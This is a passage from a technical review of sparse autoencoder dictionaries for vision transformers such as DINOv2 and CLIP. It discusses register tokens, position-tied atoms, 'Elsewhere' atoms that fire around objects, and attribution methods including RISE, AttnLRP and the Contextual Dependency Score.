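Depth could also matter. DINOv2-small has four more layers after layer 8, and registers can gain or lose content in each. Varma and colleagues have trained SAEs at layers 4, 8 and 11 of the small, base and large models, but have analysed only layer 8 of the small model.

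### Registers decoded without a dictionary

Token inversion tries to recover an image that matches a model's tokens, so it doesn't require choosing a dictionary. Anything correct in the recovered image must have come from the tokens or from the method's assumptions. In February 2026, Calvo-González and Fleuret applied it to DINOv2's class token and registers. Images recovered from the class token had the right textures and subject matter but not the right layout. Those recovered from the registers preserved slightly more of the structure, but objects were in the wrong places.

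These results fit a mixed account better than either extreme. Registers contain enough information about objects for the objects to appear in the recovered image, which favours the semantic reading over a strict version of the scene-property reading. The objects' wrong positions suggest that registers hold much less information about location than about content. The class token has only one exclusive atom but holds a lot of information about the image, which supports the view that the dictionary represents it either with shared atoms or poorly.

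*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) goes further with a trained decoder that receives only DINOv2-B's four registers, interpolates them to 256 positions and produces a 256 × 256 pixel image. The published examples include a honeycomb texture, the lighting of a cinema, a heron among foliage and an obelisk against a blue sky. They show both subjects and the kind of scene-wide appearance that Fel and colleagues describe.

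A trained decoder can add details that are missing from its input, because it learns what its training images have in common. This one was trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. If the registers encode only "obelisk", the decoder can add a blue sky because most photographs of obelisks have one. Photographs with unusual combinations, such as an obelisk at night or a lorikeet on a white background, would show whether the lighting and the colours come from the registers.

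## Atoms tied to positions in the image

Two groups of atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary tend to fire at particular positions in the grid. Fel and colleagues found one group, which includes "left-only" and "bottom-only" atoms, among the atoms with the lowest footprint entropy. The other group consists of three atoms that fire weakly across the whole dataset and mark the left, right and bottom of the grid.

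An atom is position-tied if it fires at the same places whatever the image shows. Low footprint entropy isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't measure the share of images in which the atom fires. An atom that fires along the bottom row of every image has a footprint with the same shape and entropy as one that fires there only in the 2% of images with a tiled floor. Fel and colleagues don't report in what share of images the low-entropy atoms fire at their preferred positions, so some of them may depend on content as well as position. A search for very low entropies would also miss some position-tied atoms, such as the invented left-half atom, whose entropy is well outside the tail.

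### Three atoms that fire across the dataset

Fel and colleagues found the three atoms by plotting every atom in the dictionary as a point. The horizontal axis shows how many times the atom fires, and the vertical axis shows its mean coefficient over the tokens where it fires, E(zᵢ | zᵢ > 0). Rare, strong atoms therefore appear at the upper left and common, weak ones at the lower right, even if their average activations over all tokens are the same.

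Most of the 32,000 points fall inside a triangle. Rare atoms range from weak to strong, while common atoms are mostly weak. Three atoms fall outside the triangle, firing weakly but far more often than the rest. Fel and colleagues inspected them and found that they mark the left, right and bottom of the image.

If the left atom fires on half the patches of every image, it fires about 180 million times over 1.4 million images, which is about 2,000 times as often as the average atom. Three atoms like this would account for 384 of the 2,088 active coefficients in each image, or 18%.

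The three atoms satisfy the formal sparsity condition, which only limits how many atoms can be active per token. But sparse coding usually assumes that each concept is absent from most inputs, so that a nonzero coefficient means the concept is present. Every patch has a position, so the useful information is how far left or down the patch is. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 combines a few features that are always active with many selective ones.

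Dictionaries for language models contain similar atoms. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense atoms, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of them track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. To test whether SAE training creates dense atoms, Sun and colleagues removed these atoms' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new dictionary had far fewer dense atoms, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary atoms had no such effect. The density therefore comes from the language model's activations. The same experiment could be run on DINOv2's three atoms, but Fel and colleagues don't report doing so.

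*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two position atoms in the language model GPT-2 small. One fires more often as the text goes on and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more often on earlier tokens and is active on about 35%. Both would apparently fire on more tokens without the TopK rule, which probably removes their weaker activations. BatchTopK could do the same in DINOv2. The left atom's map may end where its coefficient becomes too small for BatchTopK to keep, even if the model's own signal continues further across the grid.

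### Position from layer to layer

DINOv2 receives position information only at the input, but Fel and colleagues' linear classifiers could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, after which their accuracy fell sharply. Each classifier has one weight vector for each of the 261 positions and predicts the position whose vector has the highest dot product with the token. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

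*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the same model, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy was near perfect in the early layers and about 20% in the deepest ones, which is 50 times the chance level. A vision transformer trained with category labels ended at about the same accuracy but lost position information in earlier layers, with a clear gap between the two models from layer 5 to layer 8.

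Exact accuracy exaggerates the loss, because it treats an error of one square like an error of ten. The geometry of the classifier's weights gives a better idea of what changes. Fel and colleagues stacked the weight vectors of the 256 patch positions into a matrix P and measured its stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the matrix P extends along successive perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. If P extends equally in two directions and not at all in others, its stable rank is 2. The stable rank is high in the early layers, so the squares of the grid have many separate directions. It falls steadily in later layers, and in the final layers the positional directions lie roughly in a plane. Fel and colleagues got a similar rank profile when they replaced the classifier's weights with the average token at each position.

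They compare the change to two ways brains encode information. Place cells are neurons that each respond to one location, much like the separate directions in DINOv2's early layers. A plane holds only two independent numbers, which could be horizontal and vertical coordinates.

This collapse would explain why exact position becomes harder to predict while rough position remains predictable. With all 256 positions on a small sheet, neighbouring squares differ only slightly, and ordinary variation in image content can make one look like the next. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, predicted coordinates instead of exact squares. When they used all of DINOv2's neurons, prediction quality stayed fairly constant across layers.

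#### Removing the positional directions

Neighbouring patches have similar positions, so position alone could make a model's features vary smoothly across an image. Fel and colleagues tested whether position explains the structure in DINOv2's feature maps. These maps are made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features of an image's patches differ most. Each patch's values along the first three directions set its red, green and blue levels, and the colours usually follow the outlines of objects.

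The team removed each token's component along the positional directions and recomputed the colours. In their example, a photograph of a rabbit, the smooth regions and outlines remained. Position also corresponded to roughly the third to fifth principal components of an image, so it wasn't the largest source of variation. The map comparison is only visual, but it is good evidence that the structure doesn't depend on position alone.

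However, the classifier weights and the average tokens both come from photographs, so they mix the position embeddings with image content typical of each position. If the top row usually shows sky, the average top-row token partly encodes sky. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* subtracts the average token at each position and finds that linear classifiers then predict a patch's position no better than chance. The subtraction removes the typical content of each position along with any leftover position signal.

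### How many atoms a plane needs

Because the dictionary's coefficients can't be negative, a horizontal coordinate that runs from −1 at the left of the image to 1 at the right needs a separate atom for each end. Fel and colleagues give "left vs right" as an example of the nearly opposite pairs of atoms in their dictionary.

Sun and colleagues found the same arrangement in language models, where most of the densest atoms had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. An SAE with a learned offset could represent the line with one atom if the offset were at the left end and the atom's strength rose from 0 to 2. Fel and colleagues' factorisation, A ≈ ZD, has no offset.

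Representing every point in a plane with non-negative coefficients requires at least three atoms. Two atoms cover only the wedge between them. Three cover the whole plane if they surround the origin, for example at 120 degrees to one another. In general, n dimensions require at least n + 1 atoms.

The late layers have a positional plane, and the dictionary has three dense position atoms. Fel and colleagues don't connect these two facts. The connection here is inferred from the geometry, and the matching number is suggestive at best. The directions don't match neatly either. If the atoms point exactly left, right and down, they can reach only the lower half of the plane, because no combination of them points up.

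Two arrangements could avoid this problem. The left and right atoms could tilt upward, for example to (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), with the bottom atom at (0, −1). A patch at the top centre would then activate the left and right atoms equally, and the three atoms would cover the whole plane. Alternatively, the zero point of the vertical coordinate could lie at the top of the image. The bottom atom would then be inactive at the top and activate more strongly toward the bottom, so the dictionary wouldn't need a top atom.

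These arrangements predict different angles between the left and right atoms. The cosine similarity is −0.28 with the tilt in the example, but can be close to −1 with the zero point at the top. The atoms' footprints would also differ, since tilted atoms should both be active along the top edge. The dictionary is public, so both predictions are easy to check. A fourth or fifth position atom that fires slightly less often would weaken the case for there being three.

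### Three explanations and how to separate them

Fel and colleagues suggest three reasons for position-specific atoms, and any of them could explain an atom that always seems to fire at the bottom of the image. The atom could respond to what remains of the position embedding, as the class-only atom may. It could respond to content that photographers usually put there, such as grass. Or it could respond to the geometry of the scene, such as ground that gets closer to the camera toward the bottom of the frame.

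Altered images can distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each predicts for a "bottom" atom.

| Change to the image | Leftover position encoding | Photographers' habits | Scene geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it upside down | Still fires at the bottom | Fires at the top, where the grass now is | Fires at the top, if the model still recognises the ground |
| Shift it up by four patches | Map stays in place | Map moves up four rows | Map moves up four rows |
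| Keep only the sky and enlarge it | Fires at the bottom of the sky | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Replace it with plain grey | Still fires at the bottom | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The shift should be a multiple of 14 pixels, so that each patch keeps the same content and only its place in the grid changes. Other shifts cut the image into different patches, which could alter an atom's activation for reasons unrelated to position.

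None of these changes reliably separates habits from geometry, because in both cases the atom follows the content. Separating them requires images in which the usual content appears without the usual geometry. In a photograph of a lawn taken from directly above, an atom for grass should fire over the whole frame. An atom for ground that recedes into the distance should stay inactive there but fire on a bare concrete floor that stretches away from the camera.

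Tests on plain grey images are easy to run but hard to interpret. DINOv2 was trained on photographs, so its activations on a grey square may be unusual in ways unrelated to position. BatchTopK may also make a weak position atom fire more widely than usual, because there is less competition for the available coefficients when the image contains no objects. Testing several kinds of empty image, such as grey, noise and uniform texture, would give a more reliable answer.

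The left and right atoms are easier to explain than the bottom one. Photographs differ greatly between top and bottom but, averaged over many images, very little between left and right. Content or scene geometry could make an atom favour the left in some images, but either is unlikely to make it fire there in nearly all of them. Leftover position encoding is therefore the most likely explanation for these two atoms. All three explanations remain plausible for the bottom atom, although it fires across the whole dataset, indoors and outdoors, which also favours position encoding.

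A literature search found no published study that has tested Fel and colleagues' atoms on flipped, shifted, cropped or blank images. The closest evidence comes from studies of the tokens themselves.

### Position signals in noise and micrographs

Pawlowsky and colleagues work on microscope images of materials, in which no direction is special and a position signal is a nuisance. They trained linear models to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates of patches, fitting on about 2.5% of each image's patches and testing on the rest. They used 100 micrographs, 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of random noise. Noise has no sky, ground or perspective, so success on it is hard to explain by anything except the vision model's own position signals.

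The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and values at or below 0 are no better than always guessing the average coordinate.

| Model | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small+ | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

For coordinates spread evenly over an image, an R² of 0.89 corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of the image's width, or one and a half patches on a 16 × 16 grid. The model's output must therefore contain a usable position signal even without any image content.

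In DINOv2-small, the activations of some individual neurons rose steadily across the grid, almost regardless of what the image showed. But setting the four most positional neurons to zero only lowered R² on micrographs from 0.86 to 0.84, so the other neurons carry nearly the same information.

Pawlowsky and colleagues also replaced the source of the signal, DINOv2-small's position embeddings, with ALiBi, which reduces attention between patches based only on how far apart they are. They measured distances as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so that no patch had a special position. They then trained the altered model to reproduce the original model's features. R² fell from 0.89 to −0.91 on noise and from 0.86 to −0.06 on micrographs.

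Retraining alone could have erased the signal, so they repeated the procedure with a fixed position encoding made of sine waves. The position signal returned, which makes the encoding the most likely cause, at least for the tokens.

The altered model still scored 0.26 on textures. The texture photographs can contain real gradients, such as light from one side, that reveal position without the encoding. An SAE atom could also respond to such gradients.

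Noise images also give cleaner positional directions than averages over photographs, because they have no typical photographic content for the directions to include. *INSID3* (2026) introduced a method of this kind, and *DINO-KNN* (2026) describes the steps. A noise image is passed through the model, and the leading directions from the singular value decomposition of its patch tokens are kept as the positional subspace. Removing this subspace from the tokens of any other image leaves features with less position information.

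*INSID3* used the method to match points between photographs, such as the same part of an animal in two pictures. Removing the positional subspace helped DINOv3 a lot but DINOv2 only marginally. The position signal in DINOv2 is therefore easy to detect but weak compared with the content, which fits the low strength of the three dense atoms.

DINOv3 may yield more atoms tied to position. It applies its position encoding in every layer, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that its individual neurons became more positional with depth, whereas those in DINOv2 became less so. *AutoRASOR* (2026) also observed stronger position effects in DINOv3's later layers, using 45 micrographs. The near-zero scores for CLIP suggest that it yields fewer such atoms, so when a CLIP atom activates mostly in one part of the grid, the layout of photographs is the more likely reason.

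For the DINOv2 atoms, all this evidence is indirect. It shows that the tokens contain a position signal that doesn't depend on image content, so a dictionary could learn atoms for it, but not that the atoms in either group respond to that signal. Encoding a few hundred noise images with the existing dictionary would test this directly. If the position-encoding explanation is right, the three dense atoms should still fire in their usual places. Any low-entropy atoms that stay inactive on the noise images probably depend on content.

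### Outer patches are easier to reconstruct

Position also affects how much of a patch's content the dictionary captures. *CLIP-Scope?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents eight SAEs for different layers of a CLIP model, each with 65,536 atoms and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. Throughout training, the squared reconstruction error was lower for the outer patches than for those in the middle. The team presumes that the central patches contain more information because foreground objects tend to be there. They also warn that they haven't demonstrated any of their findings rigorously.

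This explanation is plausible, and it again attributes the pattern to how people take photographs. But squared error also depends on how much the tokens vary. If the variance is 100 at the centre and 60 at the edge, and the SAE captures 80% of it in both places, the errors are 20 and 12, although the dictionary is equally good at both positions. Dividing each position's error by its variance would remove this effect. If a gap remained, one could test the explanation by shifting the photographs so that the main objects lay near the edge. The larger error should then move with them.

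The gap in error between central and edge tokens may be specific to certain models or dictionaries. For DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* found about the same error on every token except the class token. Where the gap exists, atoms capture less of the content at the centre of the grid, so their footprints are less complete there than at the edges.

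## Where an atom fires and what makes it fire

People usually infer from an activation map that the atom represents something shown in the patches where it fires, because a patch token carries information about its own patch. The masks that Lim and colleagues make from activation maps depend on this inference. A mask that leaves only the yellow flowers visible in a photograph is evidence about the atom only if the atom was responding to the flowers.

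The map shows where the atom fires, but what makes it fire may be in another patch. In a transformer, a patch token carries information about its own patch and also, through attention, about other patches. For example, in a simplified attention layer with one head, a grass patch in a photograph of a rabbit might give 40% of its attention to the rabbit's patches. If the values of those patches all contain a "rabbit" direction with strength 5, the layer adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 units of that direction to the grass token. An atom that points the same way will then score about 2 on the grass patch, even though the patch contains no rabbit.

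An atom's causal region is the part of the image whose removal changes the atom's activation. For many atoms, this is the set of patches where the atom fires, as researchers usually assume. But the activation map can't show which atoms these are. To find out, researchers have to change the image or estimate how a change would affect the activation.

### Elsewhere atoms

The clearest counterexample comes from the DINOv2 dictionary. Fel and colleagues ranked its atoms by probe-importance score for ImageNet classification and found the expected detectors of objects and parts near the top. For many categories, they also found an atom that fires across much of the image but not on the object. They call these atoms "Elsewhere" concepts. In their examples of a rabbit, a fox and a cat, such an atom is among the three most important for the category, and it stops firing if the animal is removed. They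 don't report how many categories show this pattern.

The rabbit's Elsewhere atom fires on the grass around the rabbit, but only because there is a rabbit in the picture, so a classifier that uses the atom is using the rabbit. A heatmap of the atom would wrongly suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass and would therefore fail on a rabbit indoors.

These atoms rank high partly because the classifier averages the patch tokens, so an atom's contribution grows with the area it covers. If a rabbit covers 30 of 256 patches, an atom with a coefficient of 1 on each of the other 226 adds 7.5 times as much to the average as an atom with a coefficient of 1 on each of the rabbit's 30. An Elsewhere atom can therefore be weak on each patch and still strongly affect the classifier.

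Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading class evidence over the background has advantages, such as robustness when part of the object is hidden. It can't help when the whole object is hidden, because then the atom doesn't fire either. These advantages are also a better explanation for why a classifier would use these atoms than for why DINOv2 has them, since researchers trained the classifier after DINOv2.

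### The RISE test

To check what the Elsewhere atoms depend on, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 to explain image classifiers. RISE treats the vision model and the SAE as a single function f, which takes an image x and returns the atom's activation. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random mask m that keeps some parts of the image and sets the rest to zero.
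2. Run the masked image through the model and the SAE, and record the atom's activation.
3. Repeat with new masks. Fel and colleagues used 8,000 forward passes for each explanation.
4. For each location i, average the activations over all the masks that kept that location.

The score of location i is therefore

score(i) = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1],

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel.

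Suppose each mask keeps each region with probability one half, and an atom's activation is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise. Every mask that keeps the rabbit gives an activation of 1, so the rabbit's score is 1. A region of grass scores 0.5, because half of the masks that keep it also keep the rabbit. Irrelevant regions don't score zero, so only the differences between regions are meaningful. With 8,000 masks, about 4,000 keep any given region, and the random error in its score is below 0.01.

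In all three of Fel and colleagues' examples, the animal had the highest scores even though the atom fired elsewhere. This is good evidence that the animal is part of the causal region, but weaker evidence that the background is not part of it.

Suppose the atom can fire on 200 background patches. It fires on each with a strength of 1, but only if both that patch and the rabbit are visible. For simplicity, each mask keeps or hides the rabbit as a whole, and f is the atom's total activation over all patches. The average total is 100 for masks that keep the rabbit and 50.25 for masks that keep a particular background patch, compared with 50 over all masks. The rabbit stands out and the background looks irrelevant, although the atom can't fire without the background. RISE scores each location separately, so a cause spread over many patches gets a low score on each one.

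The scores also don't show how causes combine. Suppose an atom fires only when both an eye and a nose are visible. With the same masks, the eye and the nose each score 0.5 and every other region scores 0.25. If either is enough, the eye and the nose each score 1 and every other region scores 0.75. The gap is 0.25 in both cases, so the two maps look identical once the colours are rescaled to run from the lowest to the highest score. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to hide the eye alone, the nose alone, and both together.

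#### Masked images are not photographs

A photograph with half its area blacked out may produce unusual tokens, as a plain grey image may. An atom could stop firing because the mask disrupted the model's processing rather than because it hid something the atom responds to. This affects the overall level of the scores more than their ranking. The masks are random, so those that leave the rabbit visible black out as much of the image as those that leave a patch of grass visible. If only the disruption mattered, the scores would be roughly even across the image.

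The masks don't show which property of the animal makes the atom fire. A partly hidden rabbit may no longer be recognisable as a rabbit, but it also lacks a complete outline and takes up less of the picture than normal. Replacing the rabbit with a cat of the same size would show whether the atom fires for rabbits specifically or just for a prominent foreground object. Replacing it with realistic grass would show whether the atom stops firing in an ordinary photograph without an animal. Klotz and colleagues used similar edited images to test whole-image atoms, and the same approach should work here.

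### Negation, or class information in the background?

Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere atom as a learned negation, which they summarise as "not the object, but the object exists". On this reading, DINOv2 detects for each background token that the image contains a rabbit and that the patch isn't part of it.

A simpler explanation is that attention spreads information about the rabbit to all the patch tokens, including the rabbit's own, and the dictionary encodes it differently in different places. On the rabbit, atoms for ears and fur are active. These atoms also point partly in a general "rabbit" direction, because ears and fur in the training images so often belonged to rabbits or similar animals. If a token contains 5 units of that direction and the ear and fur atoms already supply 5, adding the general rabbit atom would make the reconstruction worse. On the grass, no other atom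 supplies the rabbit content, so the general atom has to fire. It would then be inactive on the rabbit because other SAE atoms already encode that content, without DINOv2 having computed any negation.

Both explanations predict what Fel and colleagues observed, namely an atom that fires around the rabbit and depends on it. Two further tests could separate them:

- **Measure the tokens directly.** Take the dot product of each patch token with the atom's direction, without using the encoder. If DINOv2 computes a negation, the result should be high on the grass and low on the rabbit. If the rabbit information is everywhere, it should be high on both.
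- **Train a much smaller dictionary.** With only a few hundred atoms, there may be no separate atoms for ears and fur. The simpler explanation predicts that the general atom would then fire on the rabbit as well.

Until someone runs such tests, the simpler explanation has an advantage because it relies only on mechanisms that already have support. Darcet and colleagues showed that one can often predict the category of a whole image from a single ordinary patch token. "Fires around the object when the object is present" accurately describes the atom's behaviour under either explanation, whereas "negation" is a claim about what DINOv2 computes.

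Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, report an Elsewhere atom in another dictionary, trained on DINOv3 activations from photographs of birds. That dictionary comes from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averages 32 active atoms per patch instead of eight. Elsewhere atoms therefore don't require a very tight limit on active atoms or the convex-hull constraint. This doesn't decide between the two explanations, since a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for birds surely has separate atoms for wings and beaks.

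### Tracing an activation back to its causes

RISE needs thousands of forward passes to produce a single map, so applying it to a whole dictionary takes a lot of compute. Attribution methods take less. They estimate how much each patch contributed to an activation, often by working backward through the network.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) applied attribution to SAE atoms in the 24-layer CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million patch tokens from ImageNet. For a given atom and image, they explained the atom's activation at the token where it fired most strongly. They used AttnLRP, which passes the activation back through the SAE encoder and the transformer, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to their contributions. This gives every image patch a score, and they call the map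 of scores the atom's effective receptive field.

They checked the maps with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they added patches of the original in order of importance, ranked by either the effective receptive field or the atom's own activation map, and measured how quickly the atom's activation returned. If an atom fires where its causes are, the two rankings should work about equally well. The effective receptive field restored the activation faster at every layer they tested, with a modest advantage even for atoms whose maps looked local. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods.

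#### How common is the mismatch?

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 atoms of each layer by hand and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't match their effective receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, and all of these fired only on the class token, which has no location to match. The number rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 of the 100 in layer 22.

Even at layer 22, the worst layer, the activation map was a fair guide for about 86% of the atoms, so mismatches are a minority but common enough to matter. With a sample of 100, the true share of mismatched atoms at that layer could plausibly be between 8% and 22%. The judgement is also subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and the figure covers only one CLIP model. It can't be assumed to hold for DINOv2, for which nobody has reported a comparable count.

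The mismatched atoms in later layers tend to stand for abstract or composite concepts. One, which Han and colleagues call "Despair", activated most strongly on a patch of background floor, while its effective receptive field covered some spilled pills. They report that the atom fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. An attribution map can show that both contributed to an activation, but not that both are necessary. Testing that would require four versions of the image: one with both the pills and the face, one with only the pills, one with only the face, and one with neither.

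#### From patches to the class token

The same group extended the method in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They rename the map the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF) to stress that it belongs to one activation in one image. The CLIP experiments use the same encoder and SAE training as before. The paper also applies the method to atoms on the class token, which have no activation map. For an atom the team calls "Green Image", the iERF covers green areas throughout the scene.

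Another atom, at layer 22, fired on patches with no obvious connection. Its iERFs covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the atom represents the number three. The digit suggests that the atom responds to the idea of three as well as to groups of objects. But three images are few, and the atom might respond to small groups in general. Showing the model the same kind of object in groups of two, three, four and five would test the claim directly.

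Kim and colleagues are more careful about causes than the earlier paper was. They write about "attributional evidence" and describe the insertion test as a proxy for sufficiency. This caution is justified, because AttnLRP analyses a single pass through the network without changing the image. The insertion test then checks whether the patches AttnLRP picked are enough to restore the activation. Testing whether they are necessary requires deleting them from the full image. Sufficiency and necessity can differ for Elsewhere atoms, since a rabbit on a blank background may or may not be enough to make the atom fire.

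The iERF can also fail to show whether a patch excites or suppresses the atom. AttnLRP gives each token a vector of contributions, and to get one number per token, Kim and colleagues take the vector's length. A length is never negative, so a patch that suppresses the atom can score as high as one that excites it. Masking doesn't have this problem, because hiding a suppressing patch raises the activation.

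### Editing an atom and rebuilding the image

An atom's role in the network includes both what makes it fire and what it does once active. Gu and colleagues study its effects with a method they call RecSAEI, in which they change the atom's strength and convert the altered tokens back into a picture.

They use DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, another model trained on images and captions, with SAEs on the patch tokens of the second-to-last layer. To edit atom k, they multiply its coefficient z on a patch by a factor γ and change the token h to

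h′ = h + (γ − 1) z wₖ,

where wₖ is the atom's direction. A γ of 0 removes the atom and a γ of 2 doubles it. Because they add only the change, the part of the token that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays intact. They edit the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the atom's activation, with a minimum of four. The tokens then pass through the last layer, and a separate decoder turns them into an image.

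One bird atom fired on pale tail feathers, but the images that activated it most strongly were also consistent with an atom for tail pose or for birds in flight. Increasing the atom made the tail whiter, which favours the colour interpretation. Even a perfect map of the image region that causes an atom to fire couldn't separate properties that share the same patches.

To measure how much the edited images help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model two new photographs along with evidence about an atom, and asked which photograph activated the atom more. They chose pairs that were similar overall but activated that atom to very different degrees. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 on 1,000 atoms per dataset, with five pairs for each atom.

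| Evidence about the atom | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest images with activation maps | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest images and edits | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strongest images, weakest images and edits | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edits raised accuracy by almost two points for birds but lowered it on ImageNet. Across both models and four datasets, adding edits to the images where the atom is strongest and weakest helped in seven of eight cases. Images where the atom is weak were much more useful than the edits, raising accuracy for birds by nearly seven points, and they take almost no effort to collect.

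Gu and colleagues excluded every atom with more than 20% of its activation on the background, so these results don't cover Elsewhere atoms, whose maps are the most misleading.

Elsewhere atoms do appear in Gu and colleagues' study of the class token. The image decoder doesn't accept a class token, so they trace each class-token atom back to patch atoms. They calculate how a small change to each patch token would affect the class-token atom (its gradient), and keep the patches that account for 80% of the total gradient. On those patches, they multiply each patch atom's coefficient by the gradient's component along that atom's direction, and rank the atoms by the total size of these products. For one class-token atom in the bird dataset, the top-ranked patch atom was the Elsewhere atom. This fits Fel and colleagues' finding that such atoms matter for classification, and suggests that the class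 token also collects evidence about the object from the background.

The edits have limited precision. Gu and colleagues ran the rebuilt images through the model again and checked whether the atom's activation had changed in the intended direction. It had for 64.4% of edits to patch atoms and 87.0% of edits to class-token atoms made through groups of patch atoms. An edit with no effect would pass this check about half the time. Errors could come from the atom, the image decoder or the second pass through the model. If a rebuilt image shows a whiter tail but the atom's activation hasn't increased, the image is poor evidence that the atom represents white tails.

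### The Contextual Dependency Score

The methods so far study one atom in one image at a time. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, propose a single number for each atom that is meant to show whether it draws on local or global information. They call it the Contextual Dependency Score, or CDS, and calculate it as follows:

1. Take the five images that activate the atom most strongly.
2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut two crops from it, the second shifted by one patch to the right and one patch down.
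3. Keep only the patches that appear in both crops. Their pixels are identical, but their grid positions and some of their surroundings differ.
4. Compute the atom's activation map on these shared patches in each crop, and divide each map by its sum.
5. Measure the earth mover's distance between the two maps. This is the average distance that activity has to travel to turn one map into the other.
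6. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images.

CLIP-B/16 has a 14 × 14 grid, so the crops share 13 × 13 patches with a diagonal of 18.4. If an atom fires on a bird's eye in both crops, its activity doesn't move and the score is 0. If half of its activity moves to a patch ten steps away, the average distance moved is 5 and the score is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

In each of three CLIP models, most atoms had low scores, and a smaller number formed separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the main peak and the others. The table also gives the threshold in patches.

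| Model | Threshold | In patches | Low-CDS atoms | High-CDS atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 17,329 | 7,247 (29%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 27,887 | 4,881 (15%) |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 | 22,323 | 10,445 (32%) |

Ro and colleagues interpret low-CDS atoms as local and high-CDS atoms as global.

#### What the score measures

The score measures whether an atom's activity stays on the same image content when the surroundings change slightly, not how much of the image the atom depends on. Applying the formula to invented atoms in CLIP-B/16 shows the difference.

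| Atom | Average movement | CDS | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on a bird's eye | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Fires evenly on every patch of a blurred photograph | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Fires on all the background around a rabbit | About 0 | About 0 | Low |
| Fires at one fixed place in the grid | 1.4 patches | 0.08 | Low |
| Fires on one patch of sky, then on another six patches away | 6 patches | 0.33 | High |

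The atom for blurred photographs depends on the whole image and the Elsewhere atom depends on a distant object, yet both count as local. A low score therefore doesn't show that an atom's causal region is close to where it fires. An atom can also score high without using global information. If it is so weak that a few of its patches drop out in one crop, its activity can appear to move a long way, and averaging over five images leaves considerable noise.

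The atoms that move most seem to fire mainly on the high-norm patch tokens that Darcet and colleagues identified. Ro and colleagues found that these outlier tokens can switch to different patches after a shift of only one patch. In CLIP-B/16, the class token's attention to outlier tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the crops, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other tokens. High-CDS atoms had an average total activation of 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other tokens, compared with 10.4 and 31.5 for low-CDS atoms.

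This is strong evidence that CDS identifies the atoms that make up outlier tokens in this model. Calling these atoms "global" relies on the earlier finding that outlier tokens hold information about the whole image. That finding is about tokens, so it doesn't show that every atom on such a token carries global information. Some could represent the token's large norm, which may be similar in every image.

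#### What happens without each group

Ro and colleagues then removed each group of atoms from the patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on what was left. The table gives the results for CLIP-B/16. Higher values are better for the first two tasks, and lower values are better for the third.

| Patch tokens | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
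| Without high-CDS atoms | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| Without low-CDS atoms | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |

Segmentation depends most on local information, and removing the low-CDS atoms hurts it badly. But the two removals differ greatly in size. Low-CDS atoms account for 95% of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing them takes away nearly everything the dictionary has captured. Removing random atoms with the same share of activation would show how much of the damage comes from the amount removed and how much from the type of atom.

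The high-CDS results are harder to reconcile with the label "global". Removing these atoms slightly raised classification accuracy in all three CLIP models, but it should have lowered accuracy if they held most of the information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues suggest that the atoms may hold this information in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use. The depth test can't show whether this is true, because its classifier also received the complete class token.

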